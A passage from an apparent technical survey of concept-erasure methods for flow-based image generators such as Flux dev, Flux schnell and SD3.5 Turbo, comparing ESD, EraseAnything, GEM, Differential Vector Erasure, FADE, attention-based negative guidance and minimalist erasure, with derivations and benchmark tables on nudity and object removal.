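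| Model | Training ω | NudeNet | SD-Checker | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux dev, sampled at ω = 3.5 | no erasure | 25.6% | 61.1% | 0.2938 |
| | 3.5 | 8.2% | 45.5% | 0.2936 |
| | 1 | 13.8% | 51.5% | 0.2943 |
| Flux SCFM, sampled at ω = 5 | no erasure | 32.8% | 70.7% | 0.2781 |
| | 5 | 16.3% | 56.1% | 0.2787 |
| | 1 | 26.3% | 68.0% | 0.2788 |

The remedy, training at ω = 1, weakened erasure on both Flux dev and Flux SCFM and barely improved image quality. As measured by NudeNet, it kept about two-thirds of the reduction in detected nudity on Flux dev and two-fifths on Flux SCFM. As measured by SD-Checker, it left almost no erasure on Flux SCFM.

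A mismatch between training and sampling could explain this. In the two-number example, training at ω = 1 moves the concept prediction from (1.4, 0.3) to (0.6, −0.3), a shift of (−0.8, −0.6). Suppose the edited network makes the same shift when the guidance input is 3.5. Its prediction then moves from (2.4, 1.05) to (1.6, 0.45), which is still on the concept's side of the null prediction, by 1.5 times the raw concept direction. At ω = 5 it would be 3 times. If this explanation is right, erasure should degrade more in Flux SCFM, and it did, although the two models also differ in other ways. If the network instead multiplied the edited direction by ω, as an outside sampler does, training at ω = 1 would have worked as well as training at 3.5.

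The balance between losses may also have contributed. Lowering ω from 3.5 to 1 makes the ESD loss about 12 times smaller at the start of training, but it should not shrink EraseAnything's attention loss. The ESD loss would then have had relatively less influence on the weight updates.

Ziv and Sharif argue that built-in guidance is a main reason why ESD-style erasure works poorly on few-step models, partly because it makes δ longer. Their own results give little support to the claim that length alone does harm. Shortening δ did not help, although that test is not conclusive because it also introduced the mismatch between training and sampling. ESD also reduced the NudeNet rate by 78% on Flux dev, compared with 66% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where δ has its raw length. They also tuned η for the ESD runs, and a smaller η shortens the push in the same way as a smaller ω would. A longer δ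 makes settings from older models unreliable, but tuning η can correct for that, though not for a δ that points the wrong way, as it does in some few-step students.

A cleaner experiment would train at the sampler's ω and vary only η. Until someone runs it, developers should erase at the guidance scale that users will choose. Users of Flux dev can change that scale, so developers should also measure the unsafe rate at several values of ω. An edit made at ω = 1 weakened at 3.5, so one made at 3.5 might weaken at some higher setting.

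### Models with no guidance input

Flux schnell and SD3.5 Turbo have guidance fixed in their weights, so training and sampling use the same guidance and the mismatch just described cannot arise. But the developers have not disclosed the ω used in distillation, so nobody can calculate the effective strength ηω, and η = 1 may be mild in one of these models and very strong in the other.

Comparing the length of a student's δ with that of its teacher's does not recover ω. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the teacher of SD3.5 Turbo, has a raw δ, so if distillation had only multiplied δ by a fixed ω, the student's δ would be longer by the same factor at every noise level. Ziv and Sharif found that the factor ranges from about 1.2 to 3.9, so no single ω fits. The comparison also fails for Flux schnell, because its teacher is undisclosed and the nearest public reference, Flux dev, has a δ that already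 contains guidance.

Adversarial training also does not guarantee that the guided formula holds at every noise level, because a student can produce convincing images without following it. For these models, ηω is only an analogy, so developers have to find η by trial and error.

### Negative prompts without a null pass

Built-in guidance also affects erasure at sampling time, which leaves the weights alone. The commonest form is the negative prompt, a text n that describes what the picture should not contain. As Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, explain, users of models with outside guidance put n in the place of the null prompt:

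v_guided = v(n) + ω(v(c) − v(n)).

Using a negative prompt adds no computation, because the sampler already makes a second pass. The formula can be rearranged as v(c) + (ω − 1)(v(c) − v(n)), so the negative prompt has no effect at ω = 1. When run normally, Flux dev, Flux schnell and SD3.5 Turbo make only one pass per step and never compute v(n), so they cannot use a negative prompt.

Safety guidance has the same requirement. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD; Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) runs the model an additional time with a phrase for unsafe content. It subtracts part of the resulting direction wherever the prediction for the user's prompt comes close to the unsafe one. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a recent version, estimates at each step how much of the unwanted concept is present and adjusts the strength of the guidance to match. Its estimate comes from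 the model's noise predictions, so it too needs more than the one guided prediction.

A developer can run Flux dev twice per step and apply the formula to the results, but the outside scale then multiplies the built-in one. Setting both to 3.5 would give a combined guidance scale of about 12, so the developer has to lower the built-in scale, ideally to 1.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, tested several such methods on Flux dev to compare them with their own, which corrects the velocity at each step. They used NudeNet, at a confidence threshold of 0.6, to count exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts.

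| Method on Flux dev | Body parts detected | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 30.85 |
| Negative prompt | 163 | 29.85 |
| SLD, strongest official setting | 362 | 31.61 |
| SLD, setting found by search | 218 | 31.83 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 146 | 29.95 |

A plain negative prompt removed 73% of the detections, nearly as many as the new method, but it acts on every prompt, including harmless ones. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also argue that it works poorly when the user asks for the unwanted thing by name. If the prompt c and the negative prompt n are both "a banana", the two predictions are the same, so their difference is zero and the model draws a banana. In their tests on objects, negative prompts often lowered the recognition rate by blurring the picture and distorting its colours rather than by replacing the object.

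The better SLD score is also misleading, because the images were blurred and full of artefacts despite their high CLIP score. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues attribute SLD's weakness to flow models following a deterministic path, whereas diffusion sampling is random. That cannot be the whole explanation, since older diffusion models often use deterministic samplers too. SLD compares the gap between two predictions with a fixed threshold. The size of that gap changes when a model predicts velocity instead of noise, and it changes again when guidance multiplies it. That alone would make settings chosen for Stable Diffusion unsuitable for flow models.

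In few-step models, adding a second pass does not make the negative prompt work. Guo and Du applied external guidance to SD3.5 Turbo at a scale of 2.8 and four steps, with a Canadian winter landscape as the prompt and "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed, and the colours became badly oversaturated. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the estimated clean picture, z − σv. When a model takes dozens of steps, the estimates for the two prompts stay similar in structure, so their difference is a usable direction. A few-step model produces a nearly finished picture right away, so the two prompts give different pictures, and subtracting one from the other leaves artifacts.

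### Restoring the second prediction

Members of the open-source community have tried to undo the guidance distillation by fine-tuning Flux dev on ordinary pictures until it returns unguided velocities. They publish the result as a "de-distilled" checkpoint. Users run it with classifier-free guidance applied outside the model, which restores negative prompts but requires a second pass through the model at each step.

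A de-distilled checkpoint should in principle bring back a raw δ and give η its original meaning, and its null prediction would again be used in sampling. It would still be an approximation, because the fine-tuning is done without access to Flux Pro's unguided predictions, and the developers' choice of training images will influence what the model draws without a prompt. Ziv and Sharif, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, both worked with the released Flux dev, so their results do not show whether erasure is easier on a de-distilled checkpoint.

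### Negative guidance inside attention

The other replacement moves the subtraction from the network's output to its attention layers. The network can run these layers once with the prompt, giving features Z⁺, and once with the negative prompt, giving Z⁻. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues proposed NASA, which subtracts a multiple of Z⁻ from Z⁺. Chen and colleagues found that this broke images from Flux schnell even at low strength, because the subtraction produced features unlike any the later layers had processed in training.

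Their own method, Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG), adds two safeguards. It first extrapolates as ordinary guidance does, with strength φ:

Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻).

It then compares the size of Z̃ with that of Z⁺ at every position and shrinks Z̃ wherever the ratio exceeds a limit τ. Finally, it mixes the shrunken version, Ẑ, with the original Z⁺ to get αẐ + (1 − α)Z⁺. With the safeguards, pictures kept their structure and colour at φ = 20, whereas quality fell quickly past φ = 5 without them.

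Chen and colleagues tested NAG on 5,000 COCO prompts. ImageReward in the table is a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

| Model and steps | CLIP score, without → with NAG | FID, without → with NAG | ImageReward, without → with NAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux schnell, 4 | 31.4 → 32.0 | 25.47 → 24.46 | 1.029 → 1.099 |
| SD3.5 Turbo, 8 | 31.4 → 31.8 | 29.97 → 29.81 | 0.944 → 1.118 |
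| Flux dev, 25 | 30.9 → 31.5 | 31.04 → 28.11 | 1.066 → 1.166 |

All three measures improved on all three models, but the negative prompt was always "Low resolution, blurry". These results therefore show that NAG can improve quality, but they don't test whether it can remove a concept. The evidence for removal is a set of example pictures without glasses, tigers and so on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts survive. NAG also saves little time on Flux, where it adds 87% to the time for each step, compared with 100% for a full second pass. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it adds 43%, compared with 95% for a second pass.

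Guo and Du tested removal directly with Value Sign Flip (VSF), which puts the prompt and the negative prompt into the same attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's contribution. Parts of the picture that resemble the unwanted thing attend to it more and so receive a stronger correction, while the rest is mostly left alone. Their benchmark has 200 pairs of prompts, many of them for an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. On the score for leaving the part out, VSF reached 0.420 in its quality setting and 0.545 in its strong setting. Earlier attention methods on few-step models scored 0.320 to 0.380, and ordinary guidance on slower models scored 0.300. The task is harder than most erasure, but even at the best score, the unwanted part often remained in the picture.

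The features of a prompt (Z⁺) and a negative prompt (Z⁻) overlap, so subtracting all of Z⁻ also removes things the user wanted. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts only the component of Z⁻ orthogonal to Z⁺. On Flux dev and Flux schnell, human evaluation put this method 18.78% ahead of the next best.

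All of these methods leave the weights unchanged. A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply them to every request, but anyone who downloads Flux schnell can generate images without them.

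## Flow-model methods that keep a concept direction

The ESD loss measures its concept direction from the null prediction, which Flux dev does not use when it generates pictures. A developer can instead measure the direction from the prediction for a second prompt, c₀. This prompt names an anchor concept, something harmless for the model to draw in place of the erased concept, such as "dressed" for "nudity" or "building" for "church". The direction is then v(c) − v(c₀).

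This helps on a guidance-distilled model. If built-in guidance follows the usual formula, both predictions contain the same multiple of v_raw(∅), and the subtraction removes it:

v(c, ω) − v(c₀, ω) = ω(v_raw(c) − v_raw(c₀)).

The direction is still ω times its raw length, but it no longer depends on what the model returns for an empty prompt.

Two of the four methods below, GEM and Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), use an anchor in this way. EraseAnything keeps the null prompt and adds other losses to the ESD loss. FADE also contrasts two prompts, but it compares finished images instead of velocities, so it has a concept direction only in a loose sense.

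### Adding losses to ESD

*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu et al., 2025) presents the first erasure method designed for flow-based image generators. It trains a LoRA by alternating between a lower level that removes the concept and an upper level that protects everything else.

The lower level adds an attention penalty to the velocity form of the ESD loss:

L_lower = ‖v(z, c) − [v\*(z, ∅) − ηδ\*]‖² + L_attn,

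where a star marks the frozen copy. In joint attention, each part of the picture gives a weight to every element of the text, and the concept's name occupies known positions in that text. L_attn penalises the attention at those positions, so training makes the picture draw less on the name. The training program also shuffles the words of the prompt, because otherwise the LoRA might learn to suppress a position instead of a word.

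The upper level uses prompts for unrelated things. Its first loss is ordinary flow matching, ‖v(z, c′) − (x1 − x0)‖², which keeps the model able to reconstruct those pictures. Its second loss compares the attention features F of the erased concept with the features F_syn of a synonym and F_i of several unrelated concepts. In the usual form of a contrastive loss with temperature T, this would be

L_con = −log [ Σ exp(F·F_i/T) / (Σ exp(F·F_i/T) + exp(F·F_syn/T)) ].

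*FlowErase-RL* describes the loss as falling when F becomes more like the unrelated concepts and less like the synonym, which would make it as much a means of erasure as of protection. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a successor with some of the same authors, instead describes the loss as a penalty for confusing erased concepts with irrelevant ones. A language model chooses the unrelated concepts. Older methods could choose them by comparing CLIP's representations of single words, but Flux also uses a text encoder called T5, whose representations depend on the whole sentence.

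Each round of training therefore updates the LoRA twice, first using the ESD loss and the attention penalty on prompts for the concept, then using the two protective losses on unrelated prompts. According to *FlowErase-RL*, the LoRA covers only the text-side query and key weights in Flux's dual-stream blocks, where text and image have separate weights. Queries and keys determine how much attention each element receives, so the edit mainly changes how strongly each word affects the image, and less directly what the word contributes.

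### Do the extra losses help?

Gao and colleagues reported that their method had a large advantage over plain ESD on Flux dev, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reprint those figures in their DVE paper. They also ran both methods themselves on I2P and on 12 kinds of object. Ziv and Sharif tested both on NSFW-1k, using a tuned version of ESD.

| Test on Flux dev | Unedited | ESD | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
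| I2P, body parts detected (original figures) | 605 | 506 | 199 |
| I2P, pictures flagged (later test) | 8.1% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Erased objects still recognised | 88.3% | 26.3% | 28.8% |
| NSFW-1k, pictures flagged | 26% | 6% | 8% |

All three nudity tests used NudeNet. Only the original figures show a large gap, and ESD did slightly better in the later tests, which suggests that the ESD run behind the figure of 506 was weak. Layers and training settings differed between the methods, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the attention penalty. However, they show that the ESD loss alone can erase about as much as the whole method on ordinary prompts.

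The extra losses may help more against adversarial prompts. The Ring-A-Bell attack searches for prompts that bring an erased concept back. Using such prompts, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (*GEM*, 2026) found nudity in 62% of pictures after ESD and 48% after EraseAnything. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found no such benefit on three Ring-A-Bell prompt sets (57–64% for ESD, 59–67% for EraseAnything), though EraseAnything did better than ESD against three other attacks.

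There is also little sign that EraseAnything's upper level protects other concepts. After one object was erased, a classifier recognised the other objects in 83.3% of pictures with ESD and 82.8% with EraseAnything. When three objects were erased at once, the figures were 67.2% and 55.6%.

One weakness of alternating updates is that each can undo part of the other. Fan and colleagues instead treat protection as a limit on every update. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss, g_p the gradient of the protection loss and ε a tolerance. The update direction is

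d = g_e + λg_p, with λ = max(0, (−g_p·g_e − ε)/‖g_p‖²).

The program moves the weights against d. If the two gradients do not conflict by more than ε, λ is zero and d equals the erasure gradient. Suppose g_e = (1, 0), g_p = (−0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.1. Then g_p·g_e = −0.6, which exceeds the permitted conflict, so λ = 0.5 and d = (0.7, 0.4). The product g_p·d is now −0.1, the most harm ε permits. A tolerance of zero would allow no harm, but Fan and colleagues warn that training can then stall when the gradients oppose each other. With a positive tolerance, small losses can add up over many updates. Computing both gradients would double the computation needed for training, so their practical version estimates λ with a single backward pass. They apply it to Flux and to Open-Sora, a video generator.

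### From whole paths to velocities

Grebe and colleagues start from a different kind of method. EraseFlow, which Kusumba and colleagues published in 2025, samples a complete path from noise to picture with the anchor prompt. It then trains the model to make the same path likely when the prompt names the concept. Its loss is the square of

log Z + Σ log p(z_next | z, c) − log β − Σ log q(z | z_next).

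Here p is the probability of a sampling step, q that of the reverse, noise-adding step, β a constant reward for anchor paths, and Z a trainable normaliser. This looks nothing like ESD, but Grebe and colleagues argue that it reduces to a squared distance between velocities:

1. Flux's sampler is deterministic, so EraseFlow sets q to 1 and the last sum disappears.
2. EraseFlow sets log β to 25, while log Z starts near zero and hardly moves. The expression therefore stays well below zero, and reducing its square always means raising the path's likelihood. The program can simply maximise that likelihood.
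3. The next step is to treat each sampling step as a Gaussian with standard deviation s around z − Δ·v(z, c), where Δ is the step size. Up to a constant, its log-likelihood is −(Δ²/2s²)·‖v(z, c) − v(z, c₀)‖², because the anchor path moved by Δ·v(z, c₀).

The remaining option is to train the model so that its velocity for the concept prompt matches its velocity for the anchor along the anchor's path. Concept ablation (Kumari and colleagues, 2023) already does this at single latents.

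The first reduction is the weakest, because a deterministic step has no ordinary probability density, and Grebe and colleagues acknowledge that q = 1 is only a stand-in. EraseFlow's original loss and the velocity loss are not mathematically equivalent, but they gave similar results in experiments. On the nudity prompts of I2P, NudeNet flagged 9.8% of pictures after training with the original loss (standard deviation 0.8 over repeated runs) and 8.5% after training with the velocity loss. On Ring-A-Bell, the figures were 42.5% (standard deviation 3.7) and 44.9%. When Grebe and colleagues steadily lowered log β during training, the expression's offset changed sign around step 51 and training broke down within about ten steps, which fits the second reduction.

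### Attraction and repulsion

GEM stands for "geometric erasure by contrastive velocity matching". It keeps the velocity comparison but trains on the concept's own path, as ESD does, and adds a repulsive term. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, supplies two reference velocities:

d_pos = ‖v(z, c) − v\*(z, c₀)‖, d_neg = ‖v(z, c) − v\*(z, c)‖,

L_GEM = max(0, d_pos − η·d_neg).

Reducing d_pos moves the edited prediction towards the anchor, and increasing d_neg moves it away from the original concept prediction. When the edited prediction lies between these two reference velocities, both changes move it along v\*(z, c₀) − v\*(z, c), the reverse of the concept direction.

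For each update, GEM runs the sampler with the concept prompt and keeps the latents from the first 5 or 10 of 28 steps. It evaluates the loss at all these latents in parallel and updates a LoRA on the query and key weights. ESD obtains only one latent per run, so GEM gets several times as much training signal from each run.

GEM has no fixed target, and its η means something different from ESD's. Take a concept prediction of (1.4, 0.3) and an anchor prediction of (1, 0), which are 0.5 apart. If (1, 0) were the null prediction, ESD with η = 1 would move the concept prediction by 1.0, to (0.6, −0.3). GEM's loss with η = 1 reaches zero once the prediction is equally far from both references, after a move of only 0.25 along the line between them. In general it reaches zero after a fraction 1/(1 + η) of the distance, so a larger η gives a stronger push that should end sooner. (This follows from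 the formula and is not a published result.)

In practice, a larger η erased more nudity, probably because the updates overshoot the stopping point. With 250 updates and five latents per path, NudeNet flagged 71% of pictures from plain requests for a naked person at η = 0 (attraction alone), 41% at η = 0.8 and none at η = 1. It flagged 77% of pictures from the unedited Flux dev, so attraction alone had little effect. For "bloody gore", attraction alone cut the share of pictures from plain requests flagged by Q16, a detector of disturbing images, from 100% to 2%. Grebe and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two concepts.

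The main comparison for nudity uses η = 1 and ten latents per path. It detects nudity with NudeNet and uses FID to compare each edited model's images with the original model's.

| Method on Flux dev | I2P nudity prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Plain requests | FID | Training time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 63.9% | 77% | 0 | none |
| ESD | 17.6% | 62.1% | 56% | 4.1 | 32:26 |
| UCE | 18.7% | 55.4% | 73% | 2.5 | 0:12 |
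| Concept ablation | 12.4% | 47.2% | 53% | 8.1 | 35:14 |
| EraseAnything | 17.7% | 48.4% | 42% | 3.8 | not timed |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 42.5% | 42% | 8.3 | 15:58 |
| GEM | 6.8% | 28.8% | 10% | 8.2 | 3:27 |

GEM erased the most and, on one A100 GPU, trained faster than every other method except UCE, but it also changed harmless pictures about twice as much as ESD did. The ESD result needs some caution because Grebe and colleagues tuned its number of updates but kept η at 1. Their run lowered the rate on I2P by only 13%, while Ziv and Sharif's tuned run lowered it by 78% on their own prompts. Grebe and colleagues have no training time for EraseAnything because they used the nudity checkpoint that its developers released.

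Precise concepts are easier to erase, but sparing related concepts is harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general AI model used as the judge, recognised Angela Merkel in none of 100 pictures after any of the tested methods had erased her. It still recognised three other politicians in 75% of pictures after GEM, 73% after UCE, 68% after ESD and 17% after EraseFlow. When the cartoon character Son Goku was erased, other characters remained recognisable in 95% of pictures with UCE and 77% with GEM. GEM affected Naruto most, leaving him recognisable in only 34% of pictures. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the erased character Stitch still appeared in 2 of 100 pictures with GEM and 6 with ESD, while other characters remained recognisable in 90% and 83% of pictures, respectively.

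### A classifier as the adversary

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, train the generator against a classifier. (FADE here stands for "fair adversarial diffusion erasure". An unrelated method for fine-grained erasure has the same name.) The classifier D looks at a finished picture x and estimates the probability that it shows the concept. Each training step has three stages:

1. The generator makes pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of an airplane" and "a photo of an object". Call the pictures x_c and x_0.
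2. The program trains the classifier to tell them apart, by minimising −log D(x_c) − log(1 − D(x_0)).
3. It then freezes the classifier and updates the generator to minimise −log(1 − D(x_c)) + λL_pres. The first term falls as the classifier stops finding the concept in x_c.

L_pres is the squared distance between the edited and original models' predictions for the neutral prompt. The program uses gradients to identify the weights that matter most for the concept and updates only those.

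FADE's adversarial classifier adds a check on the picture itself. The ESD loss measures velocities at separate latents, so it can be low even when the concept still appears. FADE's removal loss stays high as long as the classifier can find the concept. Fu and colleagues prove that if the classifier does no better than chance, the pictures carry no information about whether the prompt named the concept. This guarantee requires an ideal classifier and covers only the kinds of prompt used in training, so it does not rule out an adversarial prompt that brings the concept back.

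Despite its title, the paper has only a weak link to flow models, because its formulas describe a U-Net that predicts noise. L_pres also contains an error. It should protect the early steps, which lay out the picture, but the formula sums over steps 1 to T₀. The paper counts down from T at pure noise, so these are the last steps. Fu and colleagues reason that the concept may enter late in generation. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which ten early steps from the original model often restored an erased concept.

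Fu and colleagues tested FADE on Stable Diffusion and Flux, erasing objects, celebrities, explicit content and styles. They compared it with four methods for older models (ESD, UCE, MACE and ANT) and report that the harmonic mean of removal and fidelity was 5–10% higher than with the best earlier method. Training is likely to take a lot of compute and memory, because every update needs complete images and backpropagates from the classifier through the sampler. Over dozens of steps, this takes far more memory than a loss on a single velocity prediction.

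### Correcting the velocity during sampling

Differential Vector Erasure needs no training. At each sampling step, the program computes three velocities from the same latent, for the user's prompt, the concept and the anchor. In the notation used here, where velocity points towards noise, the unit concept direction and the projection of the user's velocity onto it are

d = (v(c) − v(c₀)) / ‖v(c) − v(c₀)‖, p = v_user·d.

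If p is no larger than a threshold m, the program leaves the velocity alone. Otherwise it uses

v_new = v_user − γ(p − m)d,

where γ is the erasure strength. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use γ = 3 and m = 15. (They reverse the direction of velocity, so their paper gives the threshold as −15.)

For example, let v(c) = (1, 0.5) and v(c₀) = (1, −0.5), so that d = (0, 1). A prompt for the concept has p = 0.5. With γ = 1 and m = 0, the correction removes the component along d and gives (1, 0), halfway to the anchor. With γ = 2, it gives (1, −0.5), the anchor's velocity. A prompt for the anchor has p = −0.5 and stays unchanged. An unrelated prompt might have p = 0.05 by chance, and a threshold of 0.1 would leave it unchanged too. A threshold also weakens the correction for the concept itself, but raising γ to 3 compensates.

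Counts of exposed body parts follow the same pattern in the I2P test on Flux dev described earlier.

| Strength γ | Threshold m | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no erasure | none | 605 | 30.9 | 21.3 |
| 2 | none, always correct | 22 | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 155 | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 52 | 28.6 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 146 | 30.0 | 21.7 |

Subtracting the full difference γ(v(c) − v(c₀)) for every prompt almost eliminates nudity but ruins other pictures. Correcting only when the projection is positive avoids most of that damage.

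The projection separates prompts properly only if v(c) and v(c₀) are about equally long. Velocities for different prompts share a large component. If v(c) and v(c₀) differ in length, d includes some of that component, and even unrelated prompts will project onto d. Ziv and Sharif found that at the highest noise levels, guidance lengthens Flux dev's velocity for a concept much more than its null velocity, so a null prompt would be a poor choice for c₀. Guidance should affect the velocities for two ordinary prompts more similarly.

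The threshold m is also an absolute length, so its effect depends on image size. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues generated 512 × 512 pixel images. Doubling the width and height would give the latent four times as many entries and roughly double the length of every velocity, so m = 15 would be a weaker filter. The same setting did work on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where it reduced detections from 277 to 77.

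DVE did better than the trained methods in these tests. In the same I2P comparison, EraseAnything left 199 detections and UCE left 173, and UCE's CLIP score fell to 24.56. A classifier still recognised 3.3% of erased objects after DVE, 4.2% after concept ablation and 26.3% after ESD. On one Ring-A-Bell set, DVE reduced the share of flagged pictures from 97.9% to 5.3%, while none of the three trained methods tested got below 57%. The style test is less informative because the classifier's top prediction was never the right artist, even before erasure.

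The method runs three passes per step, which raised the time per image on an Nvidia RTX 4090 from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps took 8.6 seconds and left 212 detections, which again suggests that much of the concept enters at high noise. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also tried averaging the concept direction over two sample prompts in advance. This added almost no time but left 226 detections and raised the FID to 25.3.

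### The choice of words

All four methods learn what to remove by contrasting the concept's name with some other text, so the wording of both can matter as much as the formula. Grebe and colleagues replaced "nudity" with "nudity naked erotic sexual" and trained GEM again with η = 0.3. The rate on Ring-A-Bell fell to 16.8%, from 28.8% in their main test, and the FID halved. But the CLIP score on harmless prompts also fell, from 0.307 to 0.285, so pictures matched their prompts less well. ESD gained little from the longer wording, and its Ring-A-Bell rate of 66.7% was higher than the unedited model's.

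Anchors also need to be chosen with care. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues usually choose the next broader category, such as "fruit" for "banana". If the anchor is too close to the concept, the direction between them is short and the model may still draw the concept when steered towards the anchor. The classifier recognised a French horn in 5% of pictures when the anchor was "instrument" and in 25% when it was "brass instrument", which a language model had suggested, though each figure is based on only 20 pictures. Across all 12 objects, the classifier recognised the erased object in 6.7% of pictures with the language model's anchors and 3.3% with anchors chosen by hand.

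### Why the scores do not line up

Grebe et al. and Zhang, Zhong et al. both used Flux dev and ran NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6, but they measured very different detection rates before any erasure.

| Prompt set | Unedited Flux dev, GEM tests | Unedited Flux dev, DVE tests |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 20.2% (931 nudity prompts) | 8.1% (all 4,703 prompts) |
| Ring-A-Bell | 63.9% | 94.7–97.9% (three sets) |
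| MMA-Diffusion | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Prompting4Debugging | 47.4% | 72.8% |

The choice of prompts explains the gap on I2P. On other benchmarks, the GEM and DVE tests may also have used different subsets, picture sizes or lists of body parts. On Prompting4Debugging, another set of adversarial prompts, the two methods left similar shares of pictures flagged, 16.2% for GEM and 17.2% for DVE, but GEM had reduced the unedited model's share by 66% and DVE by 76%. These reductions are also unreliable for comparing the methods, because EraseAnything's reduction was 26% in the GEM tests and 45% in the DVE tests.

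Quality scores are also hard to compare. Grebe and colleagues calculate FID against the original model's images, so the unedited model scores zero. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues calculate it against real photographs, and the unedited model scores 21.3 with 10,000 prompts but 115.3 with 480. FADE's harmonic mean combines removal and fidelity in one number, so it can't be compared with either FID score. Neither the GEM paper nor the DVE paper includes the other method as a baseline.

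## Flow-model methods that do without negative guidance

ESD, EraseAnything, GEM and DVE all act on single velocity predictions, and each needs a concept direction along which to shift them. Other methods for flow models use no such direction. Some train on the finished image, some reward or imitate whole sampling runs, and others edit the weights that process the prompt, without running the image network.

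### Training on the finished picture

A user sees only the end of the sampling path. For this reason Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, put no constraint on the steps in between. They set two aims for the finished picture x0. When the prompt c names the concept, the picture should give little evidence of it. For an unrelated prompt c′, the distribution of pictures should stay as it was:

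minimise E[log p(c|x0)] + β·KL(p\*(x0|c′) ‖ p(x0|c′)).

A star marks the original model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the weight of preservation. Nobody can compute these terms directly for a large generator, so the derivation replaces them:

1. Bayes' rule turns log p(c|x0) into log p(x0|c) − log p(x0) plus a constant. If editing barely changes what the model draws without a prompt, the original model's null-prompt distribution can stand in for p(x0). The erasure term is then KL(p(x0|c) ‖ p\*(x0|∅)).
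2. Both KL terms now compare distributions over all possible pictures. Comparing only pictures that start from the same noise x1, and averaging over x1, gives a number at least as large, so training can reduce that instead.
3. A deterministic sampler turns each x1 into exactly one picture, F(x1, c). The KL divergence between two single points is infinite unless they coincide, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues assume a narrow Gaussian around each picture.
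4. For two such Gaussians, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres, multiplied by a constant.

The final loss is

L = ‖F(x1, c) − F\*(x1, ∅)‖² + β‖F(x1, c′) − F\*(x1, c′)‖².

As in SDD, the target is the original model's output for an empty prompt, but this loss applies it only to the finished picture. Any picture without the concept would satisfy the aim behind the loss, but the loss itself trains the model to reproduce the specific picture that the original model generates from the same noise. In practice, that picture may come from a neutral version of the prompt instead of an empty one. The training notes describe moving from a source embedding to a target embedding, and the developers selected prompts that give consistent backgrounds, which would help little if the target had an unrelated background.

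Reducing this loss requires backpropagating through every sampling step, as in FADE. Storing the activations from every step would take a lot of memory in a model with 12 billion parameters, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues use gradient checkpointing. The program keeps only the latent from each step, then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recompute the activations. Memory use no longer depends on the number of steps, but time still does, because each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. One picture takes 56 forward and 28 backward passes with a 28-step sampler, but only 8 and 4 with a four-step sampler, so the method suits few-step models best. The researchers tested it only on Flux schnell, using a single H100 GPU, and they cite limited computing resources as the reason.

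Training learns a mask that keeps or deletes individual neurons, and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The mask values vary continuously during training and become 0 or 1 at the end. The argument for deletion is that fine-tuning often leaves a concept recoverable, whereas a deleted neuron can no longer contribute to it. The choice of layers matters a great deal. NudeNet flagged 64% of the unedited model's pictures from ordinary nudity prompts. Masking only the feed-forward layers reduced this to 58%, only the attention layers to 34%, only the normalisation layers to 28%, and the feed-forward and normalisation layers together to 4%. The number of training prompts also had a large effect, with 41% flagged after training on one prompt and 4% after training on 20. When the prompts were not selected for consistent backgrounds, the figure was 28%.

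The main nudity results use NudeNet and several prompt sets:

| Method on Flux schnell | Ordinary prompts | I2P | Ring-A-Bell (three sets) | Prompting4Debugging | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 30% | 79–83% | 47% | 40.4 |
| ESD | 22% | 23% | 45–59% | 36% | 43.2 |
| Concept ablation | 42% | 22% | 54–63% | 31% | 75.4 |
| Minimalist erasure | 4% | 9% | 12–19% | 19% | 41.3 |

The adversarial prompts came from published collections, so this shows resistance to existing attacks but not to one that searches for prompts against the masked model. It also doesn't show whether the loss or the mask is responsible. Zhang, Jin and colleagues argue that per-step losses give noisier gradients, but their ablations never combine a per-step loss with the mask.

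Small objects were harder to erase. LLaVA, the vision-language model used as the judge, still detected guns, knives and drugs in 43% of pictures, compared with 78–90% for the other methods. A small object occupies few entries of the latent, so it probably adds little to the squared distance. For film and comic characters such as Hulk and Batman, the rate was 10%. Concept ablation reached 11%, but with a worse FID (96.5 against 44.4). The evidence that the method changes pictures minimally is mixed. Its structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical pictures, was higher than ESD's for objects (0.45 against 0.32) but not for art styles (0.41 against 0.42).

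### Learning from whole sampling runs

EraseFlow, the method that GEM simplifies, trains the model to follow complete anchor paths instead of comparing finished pictures. Its loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to reach each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. Every anchor path gets the same reward, so training needs no detector to score the pictures, but it also can't favour good anchor pictures over bad ones.

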